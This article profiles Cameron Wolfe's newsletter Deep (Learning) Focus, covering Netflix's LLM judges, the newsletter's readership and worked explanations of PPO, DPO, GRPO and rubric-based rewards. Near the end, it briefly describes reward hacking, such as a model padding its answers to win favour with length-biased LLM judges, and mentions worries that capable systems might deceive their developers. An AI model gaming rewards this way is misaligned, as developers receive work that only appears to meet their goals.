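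Netflix uses a separate LLM judge for each criterion because a single prompt covering all of them worked badly. For tone, having the judge reason at length and then summarise its reasoning before deciding raised accuracy from 86.55% to 87.85%. For some criteria, Netflix also runs the judge five times and takes the majority verdict. If each run were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But extra runs can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, and they didn't help on precision, where the judge gave short explanations and its verdicts hardly varied.

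Four more judges check the facts about the plot, the cast and crew, the awards, and details such as genre and release date. A synopsis fails if any of them fails it. This rule catches errors well, but it also increases false alarms. If each judge wrongly failed 5% of accurate synopses, independently of the others, the four together would fail about 19% of them. That may be acceptable if a writer reviews each failure, because a false alarm then wastes only a few minutes.

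Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, judged tone slightly better still at their highest setting. Netflix decided against them because the gain was too small to justify the extra cost. Wolfe had applied much the same trade-off to research methods in his thesis.

Overall, the judges agree with the creative writers at least 85% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many synopses deserved to pass, because if 85% did, a judge that passed everything would do as well. An LLM also helped produce the reference labels, so any tendencies it shares with the judges could raise the agreement.

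The behaviour of Netflix's members provides a more independent check. When the scores for a show's synopses rose, members who saw those synopses tended to start the show more often and were less likely to abandon it early. Scores for precision and clarity were especially good predictors. But Netflix didn't vary the scores in a controlled experiment, so another change at the same time, such as new artwork for the show, could account for part of the effect.

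## The Deep (Learning) Focus newsletter

Wolfe began writing about AI as an undergraduate. He read a great deal about machine learning during an internship after his second year at Austin, and summarized what he learned in posts on Medium, a blogging site. After a few posts, the online publication Towards Data Science took him on as a writer, he told Conversations on Applied AI.

He then wrote nothing for a long time, until he started again during his doctorate. He told Stack Overflow that he forgot papers almost immediately unless he spent about 15 minutes summarising them, so he kept summaries in Google Docs, with a separate document for each topic, such as pruning. Eventually he realised that these needed only some tidying to become survey articles. He posted them on Medium for a while and then, while still a doctoral student, launched Deep (Learning) Focus on Substack.

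Wolfe's main goal is to be "a bridge between academia and industry", according to his about page as quoted in an unsigned YesPress profile. The profile is unreliable on other points (it lists the newsletter as twice-weekly), but the goal fits his career and what he says in interviews. Employers, investors and people looking for consultants have also approached him because of his writing, and he recommends writing to anyone starting out in AI.

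### Readership and schedule

The host of the Stack Overflow podcast put the readership at over 4,000 in June 2023. The 51,000 on Wolfe's front page by May 2026 is about thirteen times as many, a doubling every nine or ten months. Public interest in AI also grew enormously over that period, so the growth isn't due to the writing alone.

In 2023 Wolfe published every week and spent about ten hours on each issue. He worked on it first thing in the morning, because he found writing one of the hardest things he did and knew he would be too demotivated after work. By spring 2025 he had slowed to one article every three or four weeks. The newsletter's archive and an earlier copy of its front page together show 17 articles from 31 March 2025 to 30 March 2026. If he still worked ten hours a week, he would have 30 to 40 hours for each article. The newsletter directory Reletter still lists *Deep (Learning)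 Focus* as weekly, with 109 issues by May 2026. All the articles are free to read, though readers can choose to pay.

Broad introductions seem to attract the most interest. In September 2025, "AI Agents from First Principles" had 335 likes, while a guide to finding problems in training data had 77.

### How Wolfe explains an algorithm

Wolfe's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, which he wrote while at Rebuy, is a good example of his method. It is the third part of a series on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used to align its early chat models. Wolfe defines alignment as training an LLM to produce text that matches what its human users want.

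The article opens with the reason to learn about PPO, which is its part in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. An LLM writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People rank the answers.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences and gives any answer a score.
4. PPO adjusts the LLM so that its answers score higher.

Wolfe then works up to PPO through simpler algorithms. The most basic one collects answers, takes one small step of gradient descent, and has to collect new answers before the next step, which wastes data. But taking larger steps, or repeated steps on the same answers, can ruin the model, because a small change in its parameters can cause a large change in its behaviour.

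Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore limits the change in behaviour directly. It measures that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how much two sets of probabilities differ. For an LLM, these are the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). TRPO learns faster, but each update requires solving a difficult optimisation problem. Wolfe wants an algorithm that works on many kinds of problem, uses data efficiently, needs little tuning and is simple. In his view, TRPO meets the first two requirements and PPO meets all four.

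Only then does he give PPO's formula. For each token in an answer, r is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The advantage, A, measures how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO tries to maximise the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of the range. If ε is 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and the formula gives these results:

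| Ratio r | Advantage A | r × A | Clipped r × A | Smaller value | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No further push |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Pushes its probability down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Pushes its probability up |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No further push |

In the first row, a good token has become 1.5 times as likely. The result would still be 1.2 if the ratio rose to 2 or 3, so raising the probability further has no benefit. In the second row, the update has made a bad token more likely. PPO keeps the full −1.5, so training still pushes the probability back down. PPO therefore caps the result only when the probability has moved in the right direction.

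The article ends with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT and made this use of PPO popular. A reader who follows the whole sequence learns what problem each part of the formula solves, which is not clear from the formula alone.

### Clipping and KL divergence

In the article, Wolfe misleadingly writes that PPO's objective imposes a penalty if the KL divergence is too large. The formula he explains clips the ratio and contains no KL divergence. John Schulman and colleagues proposed this version in the original 2017 PPO paper, along with an alternative that subtracts a KL penalty whose weight adapts during training.

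The two can differ greatly. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, its ratio is 1.5 and PPO clips it. If a common token's probability rises from 90% to 99%, its ratio is only 1.1 and PPO doesn't clip it. But the KL divergence is about 1,500 times as large in the second case, if we treat all the other tokens as one.

Wolfe's statement is right in a looser sense, because clipping discourages large updates overall. For example, if one token has an advantage of +1 and another has −1, their terms in PPO's objective add up to 0 when neither probability changes. If both tokens become 1.5 times as likely, PPO caps the first term at 1.2 but leaves the second at −1.5, so the sum falls to −0.3.

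The mistake matters because RLHF usually also includes a KL penalty, which has a different purpose. Clipping compares the model with the version that generated the latest batch of answers, while the KL penalty compares it with the model from before reinforcement learning began. This keeps the model from drifting too far from that starting point as training raises its scores. Wolfe mentions the penalty elsewhere in the article, but a newcomer could easily take it for part of clipping.

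He published a new version, "PPO for LLMs: A Guide for Normal People", on 27 October 2025. A notice from November on the old article directs readers to the new one as more modern and more focused on LLMs. In the comments on the new version, Wolfe explains that every token receives its own KL penalty and that the last token also receives the score for the whole answer. For example, if a four-token answer scores 2 and the penalties are 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, the rewards are −0.05, −0.02, −0.01 and 1.98.

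Wolfe's opinion of PPO also seems to have shifted. In the old article he calls it "incredibly easy to understand and use", but in the subtitle of the new one he calls it complex. Both descriptions are fair, because PPO is simpler than TRPO but more complex than the methods people were comparing it with by 2025.

### Later articles on alignment

The new PPO article was part of a long run on training LLMs with preferences and rewards. The run began on 30 June 2025 with reward models. These usually learn from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The standard formula turns the two scores into the chance that the first answer is better:

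1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize this chance for the answers people preferred.

Wolfe's July article, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, covers a method that needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO defines an answer's reward as β × log(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the LLM now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant, often 0.1. It puts these rewards into the formula above and uses ordinary gradient descent to favour the preferred answers. Suppose two answers are each 100 tokens long, and training makes every token of the better one 7% more likely and every token of the worse one 7% less likely. Their rewards are about 0.68 and −0.73, so the formula gives the better answer an 80% chance of being preferred.

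Wolfe's main conclusion is that DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF with far fewer computing resources. It keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of PPO's four, which opened alignment research to people outside the top laboratories. He also explains that the LLM itself serves as the reward model in DPO, contrary to the common belief that DPO has none.

He proves that a model that matches the preferences perfectly is as good as the best model RLHF could produce. But he notes that researchers have found a performance gap between DPO and reinforcement learning. Both can be true because a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give, and DPO may do badly on the rest.

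The September article, on online and offline training, covers this gap. Offline training, such as ordinary DPO, uses a fixed set of answers. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers and receiving scores for them. If the model picks up a bad habit partway through, online training may correct it, whereas a fixed dataset may contain no example of the habit. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* (2026) includes a compromise, running DPO in rounds with fresh answers from the current model.

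Wolfe next covered simpler forms of online training, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO). According to Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, GRPO is now almost universal in public research on large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models. GRPO has the LLM answer the same question several times and compares the answers. If two of four answers to a maths problem are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. This calculation replaces the extra network that PPO trains to estimate the expected reward. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

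GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, usually with the same limit of 0.2. A later variant raises the upper limit to 0.28, because a limit of 0.2 holds back rare tokens, some of which may start a better line of reasoning. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while one at 80% can rise to 96%.

Maths and code suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Wolfe's February 2026 article covers rubrics, which are one way to handle tasks that a program can't check, such as writing a good story. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for a single prompt, that a second LLM uses to judge the answer. One of the papers Wolfe covers gives essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a medical answer names the right drug, which is essential, and is well organised,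 which is optional, but leaves out an important warning. A simple weighted score would be 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65.

Wolfe concludes that rubrics are a practical middle ground between automatic checks and human preferences. They are most reliable when the criteria are specific, based on reference answers or retrieved documents, and carefully reviewed by people. They also suit safety training, because developers can edit the criteria when their rules change, without collecting new preference data. The risk is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. For example, LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so a model may learn to pad its answers. Wolfe thinks detailed criteria reduce this risk, but he still considers highly subjective tasks an open problem.

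In the article on scaling laws, from about April 2026, Wolfe examines whether developers can predict the benefit of more training. They can for an LLM's initial training, because the loss falls smoothly as computation increases. Wolfe finds that reinforcement learning is also predictable within one setup, but that its scaling laws are "messy and bespoke", so one team's recommendation may not work for another.

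He also separates choices that affect how fast a model improves from those that affect the level at which it stops improving. Longer training can make up for slow progress, but it may not raise that final level. Suppose one set-up solves 60% of test problems after a day and levels off at 62%, while another solves 50% after a day and levels off at 75%. Someone comparing them after one day would choose the first, even though the second ends up better.

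By August 2026, Wolfe had combined much of this material into one long overview of reinforcement learning for LLMs, which he describes as mostly a synthesis of his own and others' earlier writing.

### Readers' assessments and second-hand results

The newsletter's front page displays warm endorsements. Davis Blalock, who writes Davis Summarizes Papers, compares Deep (Learning) Focus to his own newsletter but says it is more beginner-friendly and covers each area in more detail. Devansh also endorses it, and Wolfe recommends Devansh's newsletter in turn. Wolfe chose which endorsements to display, so they are weak evidence of what most subscribers think.

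The comments are more informative, although people who gave up on an article are unlikely to leave one. One reader of the new PPO article had written full derivations of the algorithm in books and still gained new insights from the article. Under the GRPO article, one reader questioned a formula for estimating KL divergence in a figure, and another reported a typo. Such comments give the newsletter informal peer review from interested readers after publication.

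The newsletter can't do much about weaknesses in the research it explains. Wolfe mostly reports results as the original researchers measured them, and a clear explanation can make a tentative result seem more settled than it is. He is often careful about this. For example, he warns in the scaling article that findings are hard to replicate, and that companies that keep their methods private are probably using different versions of GRPO. Readers who want to rely on a particular number should still check the original paper.

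### Views on AI and explaining it

Wolfe says little about AI policy in these articles and interviews, but he has clear opinions about how people in the field should behave. For example, he thinks they shouldn't avoid RLHF merely because reinforcement learning is unfamiliar. He accepts that there are good reasons to avoid it, since preference data is expensive and training can use data inefficiently.

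He also welcomes newcomers to the field. When Stack Overflow's host asked what frustrated him, he said "the more people, the better", because more interest brings more jobs and funding. He noted that many others complain about self-declared experts who have just arrived, and he compared researchers who sneer at LLM enthusiasts to the statisticians who once sneered at machine learning. This view is in some tension with his complaint about academic publishing, because the field's popularity also produced the flood of papers that made reviewing so erratic.

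Wolfe told Conversations on Applied AI that now that people with no technical background use AI, those who understand it have a duty to explain it. He suggested they think about how they would explain it to their parents. The explanation needn't be deep. Many people treat a chatbot like a search engine, so it helps just to tell them that it can make things up. This is good advice, but the newsletter serves more technical readers. Someone who needs that warning is unlikely to read a derivation of DPO, though an engineer who has read one may be better able to give the warning.

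Wolfe uses "alignment" to cover following instructions, avoiding harmful or false output, and being interesting to read. Many AI safety researchers use the word more broadly, to include whether a very capable system might deceive its developers or pursue its own goals. Reward hacking is relevant to both meanings, and Wolfe discusses it often. In the Conversations on Applied AI interview, he said that explaining AI should help prevent malicious use, but he didn't elaborate, and the host suggested saving the subject for another episode.
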